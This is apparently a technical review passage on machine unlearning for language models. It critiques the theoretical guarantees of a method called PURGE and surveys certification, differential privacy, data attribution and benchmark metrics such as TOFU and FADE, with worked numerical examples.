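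Even for one-token answers, the divergence would have to be measured on retained questions, because Theorem 2 averages over them. The reported figure comes from a training curve for the target Stephen King. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page in the TRL documentation, the library calculates the logged divergence over the answers generated in training, which in PURGE are answers to probes about the target. Nothing in the algorithm ensures that the model moves further on these probes than elsewhere, though one might expect it to, so the figure could understate the divergence on retained questions. If the reference model is reset every round, as in PURGE's Algorithm 1, the curve also doesn't show the distance from the original model.

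The figure of 0.05 also leaves out some targets. Zaradoukas and colleagues state in a footnote that the values are consistent across targets, but their appendix describes a handful of outliers with much higher divergence, whose models also perform worse than the rest. The appendix reports that the theorem is satisfied for all targets. It must be, because the bound rises with the divergence, so satisfying the theorem means least for the models that have drifted furthest. At 0.5 nats per answer, the bound permits a drop of 0.5.

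A sound check would be easy to run, because the original Phi-3 model is public and Zaradoukas and colleagues have released their unlearned models. Anyone can sample an unlearned model's answers to retained questions, add up ln(P/Q) over the tokens of each answer, and average the totals. The average would probably be too large to give a useful guarantee, because guaranteeing a change of at most 0.01 requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per answer. For a benchmark that already exists, comparing the two models' scores directly is more informative.

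Unlike individual scores, the divergence covers every possible score on the questions tested, including those nobody has thought of. This matters because a score can miss large differences in behaviour. In the experiments of Balbastre and colleagues, all four rewards lowered the three-billion-parameter model's RWKU forget score, but the resulting behaviour ranged from useful answers on the broader topic, with little leakage, to near-universal refusal.

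### Checking on a held-out sample

The PURGE paper has a second guarantee relative to the original model. It allows the developer to measure losses on a sample and draw conclusions about the whole retain set. If N examples are independent draws from the right distribution and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the sample average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averages for the original and the unlearned model are both within

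B = √(ln(4/δ)/(2N))

of their true values. If the two sample averages differ by at most ε_R, the true losses differ by at most ε_R + 2B.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, B is 0.047. A measured change of 0.01 then shows that the true change is at most about 0.10. Bringing the allowance 2B down to 0.01 takes about 88,000 examples. (The paper applies the formula to a retain sample and a test sample at once, for which the 4 should be an 8. As written, the chance of an error is up to 2δ.)

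This is the easiest of the paper's guarantees to use, but Zaradoukas and colleagues assume that the sample is drawn independently from the distribution of the original training data, which they describe as unknown. An outsider can't draw from it. Questions about celebrities and exam questions are a reasonable test of a model, but they are not a random sample of Phi-3's training data, so the inequality doesn't extend results on them to the retain set.

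Even a developer who can draw fresh documents from the same source may misestimate the loss on the retained documents, because a model usually predicts the documents it trained on better than new ones. In the running example, the original model might have a loss of 0.30 on the 990 retained documents and 0.35 on fresh documents of the same kind. A fresh sample of any size would then estimate 0.35. The developer can avoid this by sampling from the retain set itself, or by evaluating all of it if it has only 990 documents. The loss must also have an upper limit. Accuracy has one, but the usual prediction loss does not, since a token with probability p has a loss of −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

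### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is the one approach that yields a numerical bound on the distance to the retrained model without building it. Its (ε, δ) definition also implies a bound on utility. Let p be the chance that unlearning gives a model in some set, q the chance that retraining does, and suppose p is larger. Applying one inequality of the definition to the set and the other to its complement gives

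p ≤ e^ε · q + δ and 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ.

Adding the two and solving for the difference gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The largest difference over all sets also limits the change in the average of any score between 0 and 1, as in Theorem 2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the average utility after unlearning is within 0.06 of the average after retraining. With the same δ, the limit is 0.47 for ε = 1 and almost 1 for ε = 10.

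For convex problems, the classic way to get such a certificate is to take one corrective step and then add noise. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to 1,000 measurements by least squares, so it equals their mean, 5. The ten measurements to forget have a mean of 7. At 5, the loss on the other 990 has a slope of 20 and a curvature of 990. The corrective step, called a Newton step, subtracts 20/990 from 5, which gives exactly the mean of the 990, about 4.98. Computing it requires only the current model, the ten measurements and the curvature.

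For other convex losses, the curvature changes over the course of the step, so the step ends slightly away from the retrained model. A proof can bound this distance using three constants: the least curvature of the loss, the largest gradient of any one example, and the fastest rate at which the curvature changes. The developer then adds random noise to the weights, in proportion to this bound divided by ε, so that nobody can tell the result from a retrained model with the same noise. The constants also limit how much the noise raises the loss. The guarantee can be checked by checking the constants and the code, without measuring the outcome.

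For an LLM, most of these assumptions fail:

- The loss is not convex. It has many low regions, and retraining may end in a different one from the region that a corrective step reaches.
- Training stops when the budget runs out and not at a minimum, so the slope of the total loss isn't zero when unlearning begins.
- The curvature of a model with seven billion weights is a matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Developers can approximate it, but the proof then has to cover the error of the approximation.
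- Noise in every weight adds up. With a standard deviation of only 0.001 per weight, seven billion weights move a total distance of about 84.

Adding noise makes certification possible even when the loss isn't convex. If the developer shrinks the weights until their norm is below a fixed limit and then adds enough noise, any two models become hard to tell apart. She can then restore some of the lost performance by training on the retain set, and the certificate still holds. However, it now compares the result with a retrained model that has been through the same shrinking and noise. The certificate doesn't measure how well that retrained model performs, so the result could be close to it and still perform badly.

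### Private training before any request

Another option is to limit the influence of every document from the start. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by training a base model with differential privacy. One version replaces noun phrases in the training documents with randomly chosen terms of similar meaning. The other caps the length of each example's gradient during training and adds Gaussian noise to every update. The developer fine-tunes the base model once, then fine-tunes on the retained data for each later unlearning request.

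The guarantee follows from differential privacy's immunity to post-processing: nothing done to a private result afterwards can weaken its privacy unless it uses the protected data again. If the last stage starts from the base model and uses only the 990 retained documents, the ten essays can affect the result only through the base model. The result is then close, as measured by ε, to what the same procedure would have produced without the essays.

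That reference differs from the ordinary retrained model because it also comes from noisy or rewritten data. No theorem limits the distance between the two. Al Mahmud and colleagues rely instead on experiments, which required retrained models for comparison. Their models performed about as well as models retrained from scratch, with roughly half the computation.

Al Mahmud and colleagues cite advice from the inventors of differential privacy that ε should not exceed 1 and that values above 10 protect too weakly to be effective. The definition covers the removal of a single record, so for ten essays an ε of 1 per record becomes 10, where the utility bound above is practically 1. When the developer rewrites documents, each replaced phrase also adds to ε, so twenty phrases at 0.5 each bring a single essay to 10.

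An auditor with the training code and logs could verify the gradient limit, the noise and the arithmetic, but not from the finished model alone. The method also doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### A guarantee for each update

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the damage of each update. To first order, a small change in the weights alters the loss on a retained document by the inner product of the change and that document's gradient, so the loss stays the same if the two are perpendicular. The method therefore removes the part of a forgetting algorithm's proposed update that lies along the gradients of retained documents. For example, in a model with two weights, if a retained document's gradient is (1, 0) and the proposed update is (3, 4), the method applies (0, 4). For real models, it measures angles in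 a geometry that reflects how the optimiser rescales each weight.

Even an update with no first-order effect on the retain loss can raise it, because the loss curves. If the curvature is at most M and the update has length s, the loss rises by at most M·s²/2. This bound is relative to the model just before the update, so the increases can add up. With M = 100 and s = 0.001, the bound is 0.00005 nats for one update, 0.05 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. Halving the length of each update halves the total bound over the same distance, even though it takes twice as many updates. Nobody knows M for an LLM, but the developer can measure the retain loss after each update and stop when it has risen too far.

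The theorem assumes that the update is perpendicular to the gradients of all retained documents, but in practice the algorithm uses a small batch. With 16 of the 990 documents in the batch, the other 974 are protected only where their gradients happen to resemble those of the 16. The method also needs a representative retain set, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not suit the setting PURGE was designed for.

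They added the projection to SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and removed 10% of the authors in TOFU from a model with one billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.65 on a measure of how readily it reproduces retained answers. After unlearning, it scored 0.46 without the projection and 0.54 with it, so the projection reduced the drift but left a good deal of it. On the Books part of MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books and news articles, the method labelled GD reduced the score for retained knowledge from 0.69 to zero with or without the projection. Keeping the first-order effect small at every step evidently does not prevent a total loss of measured retained knowledge by the end.

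### From the original model to the retrained one

Most of what a developer can measure, then, is distance from the original model. For any utility score, write a for the measured gap between the unlearned and original models, and g for the unknown gap between the original and retrained models. Besides the upper limit of g + a, the triangle inequality sets a lower one:

|g − a| ≤ gap to the retrained model ≤ g + a.

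On general ability, PURGE's a is 0.036. Its score therefore differs from the retrained model's by 0.026 to 0.046 if retraining would have changed the score by 0.01, and by 0.064 to 0.136 if retraining would have changed it by 0.10.

The same split works for the KL bound by way of total variation, which does obey the triangle inequality, so one can apply Pinsker's inequality to each part. The change in any score between 0 and 1, relative to the retrained model, is at most

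√(½ · KL(unlearned‖original)) + √(½ · KL(retrained‖original)).

The developer can measure the first term but not the second. If both divergences were 0.05 nats per answer, the bound would be 0.32.

The gap g is probably small on exam questions when the request is to remove one celebrity from a corpus of trillions of tokens. We can't presume this when the request covers ten essays out of 1,000 or a whole subject. As a approaches zero, both limits approach g, so a method that perfectly preserves the original model's scores is exactly as far from the retrained model as the original model is. Because g depends on the original model, its training procedure and the forget set, but not on the unlearning method, one good estimate of g would work for every method applied to the same request.

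## Can the retrained model's performance be estimated instead?

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributes to a model's behaviour, so it could be used to estimate g, the gap between the original and retrained models. It works well for small image classifiers and for short fine-tuning runs of language models, but it has failed over a full pretraining run, even on a small language model. Substitutes based on held-out data need less compute and estimate what the retrained model would do on the forget set, but they do not estimate g.

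### Influence functions, with five documents removed

Give every training document a weight of 1, and let f be the loss on a retained question after training with those weights. Setting a document's weight to 0 removes it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define the influence function as the slope of f with respect to each weight, measured where all the weights are 1. If the slopes stay roughly constant, then

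loss after removal ≈ original loss − sum of the removed documents' influences.

The simplest model on which to try this is a single number. Suppose 100 documents each give a figure for the same quantity, and the model, fitted by least squares, is their average, 5. The right answer to the retained question is 4, so the loss is (5 − 4)² = 1. Raising the weight of a document with figure x moves the average at a rate of (x − 5)/100, and the loss changes twice as fast, so the document's influence is 0.02·(x − 5). Five documents have to go:

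| Figure in the document | Influence on the retained loss |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| Sum | 0.16 |

The predicted loss is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Retraining here only means averaging the other 95 figures, which gives 4.916 and a loss of 0.839. The prediction is off by about 0.001.

The prediction gets worse as more documents are removed. With 40 documents in the same proportions, the influences add up to 1.28 and the predicted loss is −0.28, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss is 0.004.

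For a neural network, the slopes are much harder to calculate. The classic formula uses the curvature of the loss at its minimum, so it has the same problems as the Newton step in certified unlearning. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates.

MAGIC avoids the formula by going backwards through the recorded training run, one update at a time, and adding up the effect of each document's weight on the final loss. The slopes are exact for that run if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight doesn't change them erratically.

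Each backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. A developer with one unlearning request would therefore do better to retrain. The method saves compute only over many requests, because one pass gives predictions for every possible forget set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single pass can handle any weighted combination of questions, so the developer also needs only one pass for the average loss on all her retained questions. An outside auditor can't use the method without the training data and the training procedure.

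### Datamodels

A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a model's output on a given question from the list of documents in its training data. Its coefficients come from experiments rather than calculus. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each one's output on the question, and fits the regression to these results. Each document's coefficient β estimates its contribution to the output.

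Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, used datamodels to simulate retraining. They took the original model's output on an image and subtracted the datamodel coefficients of the images in the forget set. They then compared the simulated outputs with those of 100 models they had retrained, using small image classifiers (ResNet-9 and ResNet-18). The two distributions were close for almost all images, including those in the retain set. Fine-tuning the original model to match the simulated outputs gave better unlearning than the gradient-based methods they tested, several of which did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

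Two of their findings matter for a request like the novelist's. Ignoring the effect of one training image on another hurt the predictions when the forget set contained related images, but not when it was a random sample. They also got slightly better results by shrinking all the coefficients by about 10%, which suggests the raw coefficients overstated the effect of removal.

The method is too expensive for large models. Georgiev and colleagues fitted their datamodels to between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. Each training run for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* cost $35,000, so 1,000 full runs would cost $35 million. A faster estimator based on influence functions needed a thousandth of the computation but was less accurate. Georgiev and colleagues leave language models to future work because a language model has a separate output for every token in its vocabulary,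 and each would need its own estimate.

### How well attribution predicts retraining

Researchers usually grade attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random subsets of the data, retrain on what remains each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, even if it overstated every effect tenfold, and a score of 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

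If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, then even after the best possible rescaling, their errors have a standard deviation √(1 − ρ²) times that of the true effects. The last column below applies this formula, treating rank correlations as ordinary ones.

| Source | Model and training | Data removed | Correlation with retraining | Remaining error (share of the spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
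| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, image classification | Random 1% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example from one update | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.54 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example from one update | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.96 to 0.75 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, 100 updates | Sampled blocks of text | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.51 to 0.14 |
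| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, full run from scratch | Sampled blocks of text | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.99 to 0.98 |

The two MAGIC results are impressive, and MAGIC's predictions were about the right size without rescaling. But the Gemma experiment predicts the effect of removing fine-tuning data, and the novelist's essays would normally be in the pretraining data. The predictions also became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data (up to 20%), which the 40-document example would lead us to expect.

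*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the error in an older family of methods to formulas that assume plain gradient descent, while developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales every update. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from between 0.37 and 0.48 to the values in the table. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of later updates, both of which are usually much larger in pretraining than in these experiments.

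In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran MAGIC over a whole pretraining run, using small models trained on web text and arithmetic. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update. Over 30,518 updates, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made every score finite, but the scores still predicted the results of retraining barely better than chance. The method worked well over short stretches of training, so a developer could use it to estimate the effect of removing the essays if they appeared only in the last 100 updates.

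Another problem is that the rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated when Lee and colleagues repeated short runs with new random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations of −0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across whole types of data did recur. Worked examples, for instance, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Those effects largely cancel, so the pattern shows which types of data the model is sensitive to, but not how much performance it would lose if a whole type were missing.

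MAGIC's high scores measure how well it predicts a retrained model with the same seed and document order as the original. Predicting the average retrained model requires averaging over several original models, and each needs its own backward pass.

### Stand-ins from held-out data

Another approach is to test the original model on documents that resemble the forget set but were not in its training data. The retrained model was not trained on the forget set, so its behaviour there should be similar. This approach requires suitable documents but no retraining.

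*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* applies the idea to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, and calls it approximate retraining. The method estimates the retrained model's score on the forget set using the original model's score on unseen documents from the same domain. The scores are perplexities, and the logarithm of a perplexity is the average prediction loss in nats.

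| Domain | Documents to forget | Unseen documents | Original's perplexity on the forget set | Original's perplexity on unseen documents | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 500 | 6,155 | 3.65 | 3.69 | 0.01 |
| Code repositories | 2,000 | 15,815 | 2.40 | 3.42 | 0.35 |
| Books | 100 | 50 | 7.62 | 10.11 | 0.28 |

Nobody has checked these estimates against a retrained Yi-6B, so their error is unknown. They assume that the unseen documents are as hard to predict as the forget set would be for a model that had never trained on it. But one set of fifty books may be harder to predict than a different set of a hundred. The assumption also fails when the retain set overlaps with the forget set, as it does on the date of the library's opening. The retrained model would predict the sentence containing that date better than a sentence from an unseen essay about another town.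 For the research papers, a do-nothing control would come within 0.01 nats of the target.

The paper gives no approximate-retraining figures for the retain set or for general tasks such as exam questions. For these, it requires the unlearned model to perform like the original, which amounts to assuming that g is zero. The held-out data in the PURGE paper doesn't provide the missing figures either, because Zaradoukas and colleagues use it to compare the unlearned model with the original.

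*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) presents reference-guided unlearning (ReGUn), a method for image classifiers that uses the original model's behaviour on held-out data as a training target. For each batch of images to forget, the algorithm picks held-out images with the same mix of classes, averages the original model's predictions on them, and trains the model to give that average on every image in the batch.

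The average can differ greatly from what a retrained model would predict for any one image. Suppose half the batch are cats and half are dogs, and the original model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on held-out images. The average is then 0.5 for each class, so the target for a clear photograph of a cat is 0.5, but a retrained model would probably give about 0.9. Mirlach and colleagues nevertheless report that their unlearned models closely match retrained ones in membership inference tests, which try to tell whether an example was in the training data.

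The original model, which supplies the target, was trained on the forget set. Mirlach and colleagues tested whether this matters by using a retrained model to supply the target instead. Their results supported treating the two models as interchangeable when the forget set is random, but ten essays by one author are not a random set. On retained images, ReGUn uses the ordinary training loss with the correct labels, so the held-out reference has no bearing on retained performance.

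### A test of statistical independence

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a retrained model nor an estimate of one. Its premise is that training makes a network's responses to its training examples depend on one another, because every example helped shape the weights that produce all the responses.

The test splits the forget set, or a sample of it, into two random halves and records the network's activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces) for each. It then calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistic that increases with the dependence between two sets of measurements. Recalculating it after each of 200 shuffles of one half gives a distribution of values. The auditor repeats the procedure for examples known to be in the training data and for examples known not to be. Unlearning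 passes if the forget set's distribution is closer to that of the examples outside the training data.

The experiments used image classifiers that could be retrained, so the test's results could be checked against retrained models. With a ResNet-18 and 10% of the training images removed, retrained models passed on 87% of the forget subsets when the test used the final layer and on 94% when it used the layer before. With the final layer, a method that trains on random labels passed on 84% of the subsets, and one called Unroll passed on 3%. The test became less reliable with smaller subsets, and the smallest had 400 images, so these results offer little support for using it on ten essays.

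The test assesses forgetting and doesn't provide a loss or score on retained tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to the model may also register as forgetting. Unroll failed the test almost every time, although its accuracy on the retained images was 99.4%, close to the retrained model's 98.6%.

### How small the error has to be

Suppose a guarantee limits the unlearned model's loss on retained text to at most 0.05 nats above the retrained model's. The unlearned model's loss is 2.06, and an attribution method estimates the retrained model's at 2.04, so the estimated gap is 0.02. If the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the gap is between 0.01 and 0.03 and the guarantee holds. If it is only within 0.04, the gap could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.06, and the guarantee can't be confirmed or ruled out. To confirm it, the error has to be smaller than 0.03, the distance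 between the estimated gap and the limit.

The original model's loss can serve as an estimate of the retrained model's loss without further computation. Its error is exactly g, and an attribution method is useful only if its error is smaller. A method that scores 0.2, as in the full pretraining run, has an error about as large as the effects it predicts, so it hardly improves on assuming that nothing changes. A method that scores 0.97 removes about three quarters of the error for random subsets. It is unknown how much it would remove for ten related essays, because their effects may reinforce one another, whereas the effects of a random sample partly cancel. An accurate estimate would replace the unknown g in the triangle inequality with a number and a margin of error.

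Finding that margin requires retraining, usually many times. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check in which 50 examples were individually removed from a set of only 1,024 text sequences. The check took 2,550 training runs because each removal had to be repeated with 50 seeds to average out noise.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures how much this noise matters. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing the seed produced 3.4 times as much variance as changing the training subset. By the paper's formula, a perfect estimate of the average outcome would correlate at only 0.48 with single retrained models, and at 0.77 with averages of five. For GPT-2 on a small text collection, the ratio was 0.39, so noise was less of a problem. The paper's correction for noise cuts the number of retrainings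 by a factor of two to five, but a large model would still need far too many.

Deng and colleagues offer a measure of error that needs no retraining. It correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, but they had to retrain models to establish this, and the correlation shows which estimates are worse, not how far off they are in nats. Extrapolating from smaller models has the same weakness. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally track those of models with 760 million across different training sets, though less closely on TriviaQA, the source of RWKU's factuality score. That supports using small retrained models to predict the direction of an effect, but it doesn't establish that an estimate accurate to 0.01 nats on a small model is as accurate on a large one.

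An error in the estimate is especially awkward for PURGE's regret theorem because it shifts every measurement by the same amount. Suppose the true average regret is 0.04 nats after 1,000 updates, 0.02 after 4,000 and 0.01 after 16,000, as the theorem predicts. If the estimate of the retrained model's loss is 0.03 too low, the measured values are 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The successive drops, 0.02 and 0.01, still shrink at the predicted rate, so the developer could confirm that the average loss is converging. But the measured regret approaches 0.03 instead of zero, and she could not tell whether the theorem or the estimate was wrong.

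## What do comparisons show where the reference can be trained?

Researchers can train a reference when the forget set enters the model in a short final stage of training, or when the whole model is small. In these comparisons, the original model usually performs similarly to the retrained one on retained tasks, so a method can meet the standard by changing the model very little. For example, PURGE has about the same utility as the reference on TOFU but forgets almost nothing.

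### Benchmarks with a fine-tuned reference

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented. A researcher fine-tunes (further trains) a pretrained language model on all 4,000 pairs to get the original model. To test the removal of 10%, she fine-tunes a second copy of the pretrained model on the other 3,600 pairs to get the reference. Pretraining can't have taught either copy about authors who don't exist, so the reference has learned nothing about the 20 authors in the forget set. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a reference with seven billion parameters took only about 20 minutes.

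MUSE uses the same design with real text from news articles and books. It tests whether the unlearned model still reproduces the text, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker could tell that the text was in the training data.

RWKU has no retrained reference model. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for running unlearning benchmarks, that RWKU starts from an off-the-shelf model. One RWKU test compares the model's loss on passages about the target with its loss on unrelated passages. After unlearning, the loss on the target passages should be higher. In the results of Zaradoukas and colleagues, the difference is 1.38 for the original model, 1.62 for PURGE and 5.25 for NPO. Without a model that never saw the target, nobody knows which difference is closest to correct.

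### How TOFU scores forgetting and utility

TOFU measures forgetting with a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average of p(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ p(right answer)^(1/length)

The average is taken over several wrong answers, the right answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data, and the exponent corrects for the number of tokens. If the corrected probability averages 0.3 for the wrong answers and is 0.6 for the right one, the ratio is 0.5. A model without information about the author tends to favor the right answer less, so its ratios tend to be closer to 1.

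The benchmark then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that lie below the same value. If 70% of one model's ratios lie below 0.5 and 37% of the other's do, the gap at that point is 0.33. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a largest gap at least as big as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. It is 1 when the two sets are identical.

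Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio and the word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE), each measured on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

### PURGE forgets almost nothing on TOFU

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table gives some of their results. Its last column gives the largest gap between the truth ratios of each model and the reference, worked out from the p-value for 400 questions.

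| Model | Utility | Forget quality | Gap in truth ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5992 | 1.88 × 10⁻²² | 0.35 |
| Reference | 0.5909 | 1 | 0 |
| PURGE | 0.5990 | 1.12 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 |
| UNDIAL | 0.6016 | 1.88 × 10⁻²² | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.5964 | 1.62 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.5931 | 1.62 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.24 |
| AltPO | 0.5715 | 1.46 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 |

The gap that determines forget quality only narrows from 0.35 to 0.33 with PURGE, even though PURGE's forget quality is about 600 times the original model's. A gap below about 0.10 would be compatible with chance at the usual 5% level, and no method in the table comes near that. The average truth ratio also changes little. It is 0.475 for the original model, 0.484 for PURGE and 0.627 for the reference, so PURGE covers about 6% of the distance.

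Zaradoukas and colleagues rank PURGE second among the methods on utility, behind UNDIAL, whose forget quality is the same as the original model's. If a guarantee requires utility to be at most 0.01 below the reference's, PURGE passes, and so does the do-nothing control (the original model entered as if it had been unlearned). AltPO fails, although it came closest to the reference on forgetting.

Any experiment on the regret-to-retraining theorem has the same problem. If the loss on TOFU behaves as the utility score does, the original model has negative regret before the first update, so a run that never changes the model satisfies the bound for every T and every positive constant. A test of the theorem therefore has to require both forgetting and retained performance from the same model, and the unchanged model has to fail the forgetting condition.

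A two-sided standard, which also counts utility above the reference's as a deviation, would not separate the two models either. PURGE's utility differs from the reference's by 0.0081, and the original model's differs by 0.0083. The triangle inequality predicts such similar distances for a method that hardly changes utility. SimNPO is closer to the reference, at 0.0022, because it lost a little utility. Such differences are weak evidence because the table reports one figure per method with no measure of spread. In experiments by Lu and colleagues with a larger model, the ROUGE score of retrained models on TOFU's retained questions had a standard deviation of 0.009 over three runs.

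Utility is also not the loss in the theorem. If the probability of each correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats per token, but the correct tokens are still the most likely, so a ROUGE score based on the most likely words doesn't change. TOFU would still have allowed a small-scale measurement of the regret, because the reference's loss on retained questions is as easy to calculate as PURGE's.

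### Scores that combine forgetting and utility

Dorna and colleagues deal with the do-nothing control by taking the harmonic mean of three scores, for forgetting, privacy and utility. The harmonic mean is close to zero whenever any of the scores is. On TOFU, the original model gets 1.00 for utility and 0.00 for forgetting, so its total is 0.00. The reference's total is 0.58, and the best method, SimNPO, reaches 0.53.

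The reference does not have the highest possible total, although it should, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model's knowledge of the forget set falls. The reference, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, has a forgetting score of 0.31. GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on retained data, scores 0.97. A model with a forgetting score of 0.90 and the reference's other two scores would have a total of 0.96, beating the reference it was meant to match. In practice, the privacy score prevents this because it does depend on closeness to the reference, and GradDiff's privacy score is 0.003.

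The forgetting measures themselves distinguish fairly well between models that know the material and models that don't. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set, in various formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. The truth ratio separated the two groups with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE scored 0.79, partly because an answer can share many words with the right one and still get the fact wrong.

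### Comparing whole output distributions

Forget quality is computed on a fixed set of answers, and a model's probabilities for those answers can change while its behavior stays much the same. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. The base-10 logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave the original answers word for word. Gradient ascent had changed the probabilities of the paraphrased answers used in the test without removing the wording the model had learned from the training data.

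Their alternative is called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). It adds the KL divergences in both directions:

FADE = KL(reference‖unlearned) + KL(unlearned‖reference)

For each question, one samples 100 answers from the reference and 100 from the unlearned model. For each set, one averages how much higher the answers' log-probability is under the model that produced them than under the other model. FADE is the sum of the two averages. For the yes-or-no question used earlier, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in one model and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, FADE is 0.51 + 0.37 = 0.88 nats.

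The two directions detect different failures. One of TOFU's questions asks for the profession of an invented author's father. A model that has never read about him has to guess, and one reference's most likely answer is "a professional videographer", with a probability of about 0.30. After unlearning with DPO, the probability of that answer is below one in a million, which makes the first term large. The DPO model also tends to reply that its understanding doesn't cover the subject, which the reference would almost never do, and this makes the second term large.

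References trained with different seeds don't agree exactly either. The videographer's probability is about 0.06 in one other reference and 0.002 in another. Cho and colleagues therefore calculated FADE between references and used the result as a baseline. None of the five unlearning methods they tested got as low as this baseline. NPO and DPO often levelled off well above it, while gradient ascent and a variant with extra training on retained data moved further away as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss had near-ideal forget quality and utility after removing 10% of TOFU, but its most likely answer to the question about the father was the word "the" repeated many times.

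They found the same with image generators. When the task was to forget Monet's style, the original model's FADE was 84, and the four unlearning methods ended between 172 and 335. The FADE between two retrained reference models was 0.27. The original model was therefore closer to a retrained model than any of the unlearned models were, although two of the methods scored at least 99% on the benchmark's own test of forgetting.

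These results concern the forget set, so they don't contradict a theorem about retained tasks. Cho and colleagues note that FADE can also be applied to retained questions. It would be a stricter test there than regret, because it is zero only if the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities. A large FADE is harder to interpret. FADE has no upper limit, and a collapsed model that assigns probabilities like e^−1800 to sensible answers can dominate any average. A large value means that the two models are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't measure how much worse one of them is to use.

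### A close relative of PURGE, with the retrained model alongside

Lu and colleagues report results for retrained models alongside those for their own method, DareU. Like PURGE, DareU uses reinforcement learning, but it relies on a small classifier where PURGE uses a list of forbidden terms. The classifier predicts which data owner's documents an answer came from, and DareU rewards answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the forget set. DareU also has a KL penalty, which PURGE lacks, for drifting from the original model on the retain set.

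The tests used TOFU and 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject categories, with one category as the forget set. All scores below are ROUGE recall, the share of the correct text that appears in the model's answer.

| Model and data | Forget set: original | Forget set: retrained | Forget set: DareU | Retain set: original | Retain set: retrained | Retain set: DareU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
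| Llama2-7B, TOFU | 0.908 | 0.381 | 0.407 | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-8B, TOFU | 0.848 | 0.375 | 0.465 | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.718 |
| Llama2-7B, abstracts | 0.825 | 0.172 | 0.456 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-8B, abstracts | 0.779 | 0.170 | 0.405 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.659 |

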